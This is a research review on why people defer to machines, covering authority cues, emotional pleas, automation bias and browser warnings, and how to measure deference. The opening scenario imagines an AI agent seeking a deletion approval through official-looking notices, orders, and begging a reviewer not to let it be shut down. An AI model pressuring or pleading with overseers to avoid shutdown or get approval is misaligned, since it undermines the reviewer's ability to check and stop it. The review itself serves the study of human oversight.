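# How authority cues and emotional appeals make people defer to machine instructions

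## What deference is and how it is measured

People sometimes follow a machine's instruction when they would have decided differently on their own. Researchers in psychology, computer security and human-computer interaction have studied this deference under several names, including overreliance, compliance and obedience. It matters more now that companies use AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, because the usual safeguard is a person who approves or stops the agent's actions. That safeguard is weaker if the agent's messages can sway the person.

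Suppose a software company uses an agent to tidy its storage. The agent cannot delete anything until a human reviewer clicks "approve", and it has asked to delete an old customer database. In the plainest version of the request, the agent adds only that the database is a duplicate and is safe to delete. In a second version, a notice appears in the platform's own colours, with a shield icon and the words "Policy check passed". In a third, the company has put the agent in charge of the maintenance shift, and the message reads "Approve the deletion now". In a fourth, the agent writes that the company will shut it down if the reviewer rejects the request, and begs the reviewer not to let that happen. The database is the same in every version, so any difference in the reviewer's decision must come from the message.

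### Deference, authority and emotion

Deference means following a machine's instruction because the machine gave it. If an agent asks to delete a duplicate database, and a reviewer opens the database, confirms that it is a duplicate and approves the deletion, the reviewer has agreed with the agent without deferring to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) borrows a strict version of the idea from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Her "pre-emption thesis" holds that a trusted authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence, rather than being one more thing to weigh. Most deference to machines is probably milder, and sways someone who was already half decided.

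Deference is an act rather than a feeling. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Reviewers' statements in a survey that they distrust an agent are therefore weak evidence of whether they will follow its instructions.

An authority cue is a feature of a message or its source that signals expertise, official status or a right to give orders. Examples include the shield icon and the citations, assertive phrasing and confident tone that Ibrahim and colleagues describe as "expert mimicry" in language models. In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed expertise and position as separate sources of influence, along with reward, punishment and personal attachment. People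 follow an expert because the expert is probably correct, but they follow someone in a position of authority because that person has the right to decide, even when the decision is poor. Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiments examined authority in a face-to-face setting.

Proof that a machine makes mistakes should weaken its authority as an expert, but it doesn't necessarily weaken authority based on position, since employees often carry out orders they think are mistaken. Many real cues combine the two kinds of authority. For example, "Policy check passed" suggests both that a competent process has examined the file and that the file meets the company's rules.

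Lack and colleagues deal only with expertise. They argue that when a chatbot displays its "reasoning" step by step, users start to see it as able to think, but that this alone does not make them defer. People know that other humans can think, yet they would not trust most of them to calculate a drug dose. On this account, users defer because they also believe the machine knows better. The argument is conceptual and leaves out cases in which people do as a machine asks without believing it is right.

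Many of those cases involve emotional appeals, which are messages meant to get people to comply by arousing a feeling such as guilt, pity, fear or curiosity. An emotional appeal is a plea when the machine asks for something on its own behalf, as in the version where the agent begs. A reviewer might be fairly sure that the deletion is a mistake but approve it anyway out of pity.

### What oversight requires

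An overseer is a person whose job includes checking, approving, correcting or stopping an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour creates risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who approves everything provides no oversight.

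*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet: the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The reviewer can still click "reject" after reading any of the messages about the database. Any damage the messages do comes through the other conditions, by leading the reviewer to rely on the message instead of understanding the situation, or by giving the reviewer a motive unrelated to the job.

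The consolidated text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output and can halt the system with a stop button or similar means. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Article 14 mentions no other kind of deference and does not specifically cover orders or pleas. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment delayed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems designated as high-risk through Annex III.

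### Why a compliance rate needs a baseline

Nobody can see the "because" in "because it says so" by watching one reviewer click one button. It shows up only in a comparison. The basic measure of deference is

D = P(comply with the cue) − P(comply without the cue)

where P stands for the proportion of people who do what the message asks. D runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when the cue changes nothing and negative when the cue puts people off.

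A hypothetical experiment illustrates the subtraction. Two hundred reviewers each receive one request to delete a database. Of these, 100 chosen at random see the request with the shield notice, and the other 100 see the request alone. In each group, half the reviewers are asked to delete a duplicate, which is safe to delete, and half are asked to delete the only copy of the company's customer records. Of the 100 who see the notice, 80 approve.

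Four in five reviewers who saw an official-looking notice approved the request, but so did 70 of the 100 who saw no notice, perhaps because most requests are harmless and they had other work to do. The 80% approval rate therefore doesn't measure deference to the notice. D, the difference between the two rates, is 0.80 − 0.70, or ten percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the notice may have had no effect.

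The total also doesn't show which deletions received the extra approvals, which matters more than how many there were. Suppose the company repeats the experiment with a new notice that links to the supposed duplicate so that reviewers can compare the two files, and the group without a notice behaves as before.

| What reviewers saw | Safe deletions approved | Harmful deletions approved | All approvals |
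|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Shield notice | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
| Notice with a link | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80 of 100 |

Both notices have the same compliance rate and the same D, but all ten extra approvals for the notice with a link went to safe deletions, while the extra approvals for the shield notice all went to harmful ones. Wrongful deference is deference to a machine's mistaken or harmful answer or instruction. Measuring it requires a separate subtraction within the harmful cases alone, which gives 20 points (80% minus 60%) for the shield and zero for the link. Trust in the notice with a link was justified, and a company that tried to eliminate all deference would lose that trust too.

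Half the requests in this experiment are harmful, a rate no company would tolerate for long. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, the shield notice would raise the overall approval rate by just a fifth of a percentage point. An analyst who tracked only that rate would miss that reviewers were approving a third more of the harmful deletions.

Studies of AI advice often get their baseline instead by having each participant answer alone, then see the machine's advice, then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step design in 20 of them. It shows which individuals changed their minds, whereas a comparison between groups shows only the net shift. But as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice.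 The design also makes people form an opinion before they see the machine's, which a hurried reviewer facing an approval prompt may never do.

Researchers do not agree on which outcomes to count as failures. A reviewer might wrongly think a deletion is safe, read the agent's equally wrong assurance and approve the deletion. In the older tradition that Raees and Papangelis describe, this is over-reliance because the person followed bad advice. A newer approach excludes the case because the advice did not change the decision. The newer approach is closer to measuring deference as a difference from a baseline, and error counts from the two traditions are not interchangeable. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, many of them crowd workers, so even a sound measurement may describe people quite unlike trained overseers.

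Orders and pleas raise a further difficulty because a message such as "please don't switch me off" cannot be false in the way an answer can. Complying with such a message is wrongful when the act itself is harmful or goes against the overseer's role, and the experimenter has to decide whether the act meets either condition before anyone takes part.

### Reading odds ratios and Cohen's d

For yes-or-no outcomes, many published studies report an odds ratio rather than a difference in percentages. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. Among reviewers facing a harmful deletion, 40 who saw the shield notice approved it and 10 rejected it, so the odds of approval were 4 to 1. Without the notice, 30 approved and 20 rejected, so the odds were 1.5 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7.

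The notice raised approvals by only a third, from 30 to 40, but the odds ratio can easily be misread as meaning that they nearly tripled. This confusion is common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a real trial of subsidised malaria tests with an odds ratio of 2.7, in which people offered the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to get tested. Judging practical importance from an odds ratio also requires knowing the baseline, since a ratio of 2.7 can mean a rise from 60% to 80% or from 5% to about 12%.

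Cohen's *d* is the usual measure for outcomes on a scale, such as the seconds a person hesitates before pressing a stop button. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals around their group's average. If people who read a plea hesitate for 14 seconds on average, people who read nothing hesitate for 10, and the standard deviation is 8 seconds, *d* is 0.5. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the size of *d* with a sample of men's and women's heights, in which *d* was 0.86 and a man picked at random had a 72% chance of being taller than a woman picked at random.

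The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and researchers still use these labels. Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, object that these cut-offs have no empirical basis. They cite a tally of published results in social psychology that puts small, medium and large at 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, which places a *d* of 0.5 about halfway between medium and large. Either set of labels is a poor guide to consequences, because a small shift in how people treat harmful requests adds up when an agent sends thousands of them.

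### Why a message might work, or backfire

A machine's orders and pleas can only work if people see it as more than a tool. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people do. According to their "media equation", which holds that media equal real life, people automatically apply social rules such as politeness to computers without believing that the computer is a person. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018) lists the cues that suffice on this theory as interactivity, language and a role traditionally filled by a human, and a chatbot has all three.

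The theory is less well supported than its fame suggests. One of its founding experiments, with ten people per condition, found that students rated a computer tutor more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than on another one, apparently out of politeness. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference (*d* = −0.03). Heyselaar suggests that the effect holds only while a technology is new. Participants today may also assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite to both machines. Either way, a finding about one generation of machines and users may not apply to the next.

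Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1986 elaboration likelihood model describes two routes by which a message can persuade. People taking the central route think through the arguments, while people taking the peripheral route rely on shortcuts such as how expert the source looks or how the message makes them feel. Which route they take depends on whether they have the motivation and ability to think the matter over, and a reviewer with forty requests in the queue may be short of both. Authority cues and emotional appeals can act as shortcuts, but a careful reader can also treat a source's expertise as evidence, and a frightening warning can make someone stop and look.

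Pressure can also make people less willing to comply. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose "reactance". *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns, notes that people often find "you must" and "you have to" more threatening than "you may" or "consider". More authority does not reliably reduce resistance. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* reports that some early work found more resistance to seemingly more credible sources, though later findings are inconsistent. People can also refuse because they are concerned about deception, which *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* counts as a separate motive from reactance. A reviewer who rejects the begging agent's request may simply suspect a trick.

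Reactance makes D harder to interpret. If "Approve the deletion now" leads ten reviewers in a hundred to approve and irritates ten others into refusing, the two effects cancel and D is zero, even though the order changed twenty decisions.

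## Automation bias: deference to a plain answer

A machine can change what people do just by stating an answer, without giving orders or appealing to emotion, because many people who could check the answer don't. Researchers first described this habit, called automation bias, in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring pilots used to do, and later found it in medicine.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer deletes a company's only copy of a database because an agent said it was a duplicate. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the agent corrupts a file and leaves it out of its report, a reviewer who reads only the report will not open the file. Nobody has asked the reviewer to do anything, but the reviewer still relies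 on the machine by assuming that anything missing from the report is fine.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with the help of a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions with people who flew without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that there were 80 student volunteers, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

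Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that required a response. Half the students also had an automated monitor, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

The monitor displayed nothing during six events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%), so the monitor's presence raised the rate of omission errors by about 38 percentage points. During six other events, the monitor made recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because students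 without a monitor had no bad recommendations to follow.

In the NASA report, students with the monitor responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. The 1999 abstract states that people without the computer performed better, but in the report this is true only for the events on which the monitor failed. The monitor improved the total score but also introduced a new kind of error, a pattern that recurs in later studies.

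### Why people stop checking

Saving effort is the best supported cause of automation bias. In a follow-up, Skitka tested whether people dismiss contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while its gauges indicated a fault in the other, and they were told how reliable each source was. The bias disappeared. The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always trust the gauges) to +1 (always trust the computer), and students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that people in the simulator were mostly failing to look at the gauges rather than discounting them, although a written scenario with no time pressure is very different from flying an aircraft.

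In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work it took to reject an AI's answer. They had 2,784 online workers check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants, chosen at random, only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra step made people accept more of the figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). The greater willingness to accept the machine's answer matters most in jobs where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

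Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. No group did the task without AI suggestions, so participants may have missed some errors because they didn't know the rules, not because they deferred to the AI. Still, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

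Misplaced trust is not a straightforward cause of automation bias. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. People who viewed AI favourably missed more planted errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. However, the experiment could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half the participants had filled in the attitude survey. In the flight simulator, students underestimated the monitor's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but still followed about two-thirds of its bad recommendations. A low opinion of a machine does not guarantee that someone will check its next message, although students who thought the monitor gave more bad recommendations did make fewer errors.

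Divided attention from the joystick task does not by itself explain the misses, because students without the monitor had the same task and missed almost nothing. The monitor did not free up attention for steering either, since students who had it steered no better. A busy person may drop whichever task a machine seems to be covering, but the workers checking emissions figures missed errors too, and they had no competing task.

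The last possible cause is diffuse responsibility, the feeling that a job partly belongs to someone or something else. Students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had already noticed in themselves.

### Doctors who receive wrong answers

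Professional training offers only partial protection. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives these results:

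| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These falls overstate wrongful deference because they are measured against results with right advice, rather than with no advice. They therefore include the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. The study also built up the radiologists' trust before introducing wrong advice, at an error rate of three in ten.

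*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has a better baseline, because the same nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone but only 7 of 30 when they could see the AI's marks, a shift of 40 percentage points. The shift was 13 points for moderately experienced readers and zero for very experienced ones. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the mammography results suggest they are not.

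A randomized trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the kind of assistant that doctors now use. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. Scores fell even though consulting the recommendations was optional and, according to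 NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did so.

Both groups had an AI, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. Another experiment suggests they would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

Evidence from ordinary practice is thinner and more mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable from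 those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about rare wrong answers, because copying those would barely change the average note.

### Working out wrongful deference

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who treat skin conditions answered multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's choice, with passages cited in its support, and could change their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

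Wrongful deference shows up where the doctor started out right and the model was wrong. There were 48 such decisions, and in 17 of them the doctor gave up the right answer. The baseline comes from the 473 decisions in which the doctor started out right and the model agreed. The doctors abandoned 23 right answers in total, which leaves 6 in this group. The difference is

17/48 − 6/473 = 0.354 − 0.013 ≈ 0.34

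or 34 percentage points of wrongful deference.

The true figure may be lower, because questions that fool a model are probably harder, and some doctors would have wavered over them on a second look even without advice. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice. The sample of 48 is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 35% who gave up a right answer is wide, from about 22% to 49%.

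The same doctors gained far more from the model than they lost. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong and the model was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of them. The model was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, so doctors who always copied it would have scored 87.5%, about five points better than they did using their judgment. Judged only by average score, the doctors deferred too little. But an overseer is there to catch the model's errors, and one who always copied the model would miss all 92.

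The citations seem to have made a large difference. Doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Some may have read a passage generously because they were already leaning towards that answer.

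### Long explanations as a sign of expertise

A plain answer often comes with an explanation, and readers can take its fluency or length as a sign that the source knows the subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments that varied the length of the explanation, people were most confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model gave only a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

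The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's scores, the probability of rating a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, a negligible difference. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 in the companion experiments, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey. Most participants could not supply this information themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model.

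The models in that study are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. The effect of length depends more on readers, so it may have changed less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result from 28 people who predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

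Explanations can change people's actions as well as their ratings. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a guide robot away from the crowd if it explained its directions.

### Following a robot that has already erred

People can keep deferring to a machine even after they have watched it fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested this with a staged fire. A robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it entering the wrong room and driving in circles. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot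 was pointing to a back exit, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed its directions.

The robot's earlier mistakes had no visible effect, but the groups were small. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow a robot that had failed them, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it by chance about one time in twenty.

It is harder to say why the volunteers followed the robot. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and its makers suspect that it became an "authority figure", so this was not deference to a plain answer alone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possibilities that the researchers raised, including politeness, a wish to complete the experiment and a sense that there was no real danger. *The Development of Overtrust* instead suggests that feeling real danger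 makes people hand over responsibility, noting that people in earlier virtual versions did not follow a faulty robot. The experiment doesn't settle whether the volunteers followed because they felt safe or because they felt afraid.

Errors during the emergency itself did change how people responded to the robot, and they are harder to ignore than a machine's past record. In a later round, the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. That fits the written aircraft scenario, in which students used contrary evidence sensibly when it was right in front of them.

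### What the remedies achieve and cost

Making people decide first forces them to look at the evidence before they see the machine's answer. It did not prevent deference among the dermatology doctors, who had all committed to an answer and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. Whether it reduced deference is unknown, because no group saw the model's answer straight away. Most experiments on AI advice share this limitation, because everyone in them answers first. Deciding first also means doing the whole task every time, which uses up much of the time the machine was meant to save. To prevent omission errors, the person would have to inspect everything the machine covers, not only the items it flags.

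Holding people accountable costs less, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers held some pilots accountable for how they handled simulated flights, and this did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing instrument readings that had never appeared, so an overseer's account of having checked is poor evidence. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and accuracy did not improve, though a larger or more attainable reward might have worked.

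In a second simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a co-pilot to share the monitoring, displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation, and telling students that they must verify every one did not reduce either kind of error.

Students who were taught about automation bias itself, including both error types and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six bad recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The effect was just short of large by Cohen's labels (*d* of about 0.75). However, these students still followed more than two in five bad recommendations, and the training did not reduce omission errors.

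More general AI training has not solved the problem either. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still lost accuracy when the recommendations were wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped. Letting people see errors is even less promising. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three correct AI suggestions and others three wrong ones, and found no meaningful difference in how they treated the next seven. Explicit warnings can also fail. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice after hearing that the system was unreliable.

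Another option is to change the machine's wording. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that wrote "I am not sure" when the model's internal probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. The method also depends on internal probabilities that track whether the model's answers are right. It might help an overseer more than someone taking a quiz, since an overseer who doubts an answer can reject it or ask a colleague instead of producing a better one.

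## Official-looking warnings: when people obey and when they ignore them

Unlike a plain answer, a warning tells people what to do, usually to stop or turn back. It often carries authority cues such as a shield, a company logo or a mention of a security team. Some of the best evidence on how people respond comes from web browsers, whose makers can record what millions of users do when a real warning fills the screen.

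### Where a warning loses people

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the communication-human information processing model, which follows a warning from its source, through a channel such as a label or a screen, to the person who receives it. That person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and care enough to act on it. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) divides noticing into two stages, in which the warning catches people's attention and then holds it. A failure at any stage can stop the process.

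If each stage depends on the one before, the chance of compliance is a product:

P(comply) = P(notice) × P(understand, having noticed) × P(believe, having understood) × P(act, having believed)

Even if four in five people get past each stage, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, will comply.

Many warnings fail because people don't notice or read them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people browsing normally looked at the lock icon that marks a secure connection. Interrupting people helps. In a simulated phishing attack, in which a fake site tries to collect passwords, 90% of people fell for it when Internet Explorer's warning let them carry on, compared with 45% when the warning blocked the page. But people can also dismiss an interruption without reading it. In another experiment, 15 of 22 people clicked through a pop-up warning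 unread, and only one could later recall what it said.

People who do read a warning may misunderstand it. A browser displays a certificate warning when it cannot confirm that it has a private, SSL-encrypted connection to the genuine site. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or someone may have set up the site badly. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that people often take these warnings to be about viruses. A warning on a bank's site is usually more reason for concern, since a well-run site seldom sets off a false alarm, but six people in one interview study thought they could ignore such warnings because banks have good security.

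People are less likely to believe a warning when warnings are often wrong, or when they trust the site more than the browser. Even people who believe a warning may ignore it if they feel they have little to lose. In a study of 57 people who saw certificate warnings while logging in to a bank's site, 53% clicked through overall, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

### Five wordings of the same warning

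A better-written warning might solve most of these problems. In *Reading this may harm your computer*, Modic and Anderson (2014) tested whether scammers' persuasion techniques could make people heed warnings. They showed versions of Google Chrome's malware warning to more than 500 people. According to SKK Technologies (2019), they recruited these people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

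One version of the warning used standard text. A second appealed to authority, with the page "reported and confirmed by our security team to contain malware". A third used a concrete threat that the site would "try to infect your computer with malware" that steals bank and card details for fraud. A fourth used a vague threat: "It is possible the page contains software that may harm your computer." The fifth relied on social influence.

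Threatpost's *Using Psychology To Create A Better Malware Warning* reports that people mostly heeded the warning whatever it said. The concrete threat was the strongest predictor of refusing to click through, and authority came second. Anderson explained on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, that the authority wording worked on people who trusted their browser's maker. Social influence didn't work, which surprised both researchers, yet participants said they would be more likely to ignore a warning if friends, especially Facebook friends, told them the site was safe. Other people's opinions may have more influence when those people give them directly than when a browser warning mentions them.

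Nine in ten participants kept their browser's malware warnings switched on. Anderson said that those who had switched them off, or would have if they had known how, ignored warnings anyway. Most were men with little trust in authority, and they were either IT experts or people who found the warnings confusing. The finding about experts is uncertain, because a blog reader quoted one passage of the study linking computer skills with switching warnings off and another linking them with keeping warnings on. Distrust of authority is more informative, since a warning that cites a security team gives people little reason to obey if they don't trust that team.

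Because participants were answering a survey and no computer was actually infected, the ranking of the wordings is more informative than the level of compliance.

### Is a concrete threat information or an appeal to fear?

A warning that a page steals bank details is more informative than a warning that it "might harm your computer", and gives people a better reason to leave. It is also more frightening, and it counts as an emotional appeal to the extent that people turn back because of the fear rather than the facts.

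Research on physical warnings has the same difficulty. Wogalter and colleagues recommend "Severe lung injury can result" over "You could be injured", and cite studies that link explicit warnings to both a better understanding of the hazard and a greater sense of danger. Since the two rise together, the success of explicit warnings cannot show which of them changes behaviour.

Modic and Anderson's concrete and vague warnings differed in certainty as well as vividness. In the concrete version, the site "has been confirmed" to contain dangerous software, while in the vague one this was only a possibility. People may have responded partly to the greater certainty, and "confirmed" is a mild authority cue because it implies that somebody has checked.

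A field experiment by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, roughly tested the effect of fear without extra information. The researchers added a drawing of a criminal staring at the viewer to real certificate warnings, and the share of warnings that users clicked through fell only slightly, from 67.9% to 66.5%. They suggest that the picture may have aroused fear. A small drawing is unlikely to frighten people much, so fear could still play a larger role, but the facts probably account for most of the concrete threat's advantage.

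People who turn back are deferring to the browser, because they cannot check the page for malware themselves and are relying on the browser's warning for both the danger and its details. A false warning could mention a stolen bank account as easily as a true one.

### What millions of users did

Akhawe and Felt recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million real warnings in mid-2013. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the page.

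| Type of warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These browsers are long out of date, but the figures overturned a common belief, encouraged by laboratory studies, that users ignore security warnings altogether. In one such study, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When another team repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

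Nearly everyone who sees a browser warning would have opened the page without it. The share who turn back is therefore close to D, the difference a message makes to compliance. For malware and phishing warnings, D is roughly 77 to 93 percentage points. Almost all of this deference was justified, because the list of dangerous sites behind these warnings was very rarely wrong.

Certificate warnings had many more false alarms, which gave users some reason to doubt them. The gap between the two browsers is harder to interpret, partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. That person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox, a rate of 50%, and nine of ten in Chrome, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked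 users completely from some important sites with certificate problems, so its figures left out warnings that people might have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

Technical skill did not make users more obedient. Users of the most experimental version of Chrome, which attracts enthusiasts, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the ordinary version. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers inferred skill from the choice of software. Still, it is consistent with Anderson's summary, which describes IT experts who did not find warnings useful.

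### Obeying without understanding

In 2014 Google tried to make Chrome's certificate warning clearer and more effective. The old text said the site had presented "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new text said attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards". The new layout gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

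Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of early versions of Chrome to different combinations of warning text and layout. With the old text and layout, users turned back from 30.9% of warnings. The new text alone raised this to 32.1%, a gain of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.8 to 3.2). The new text and layout together raised it to 58.3%. After Google released the redesign to everyone, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%.

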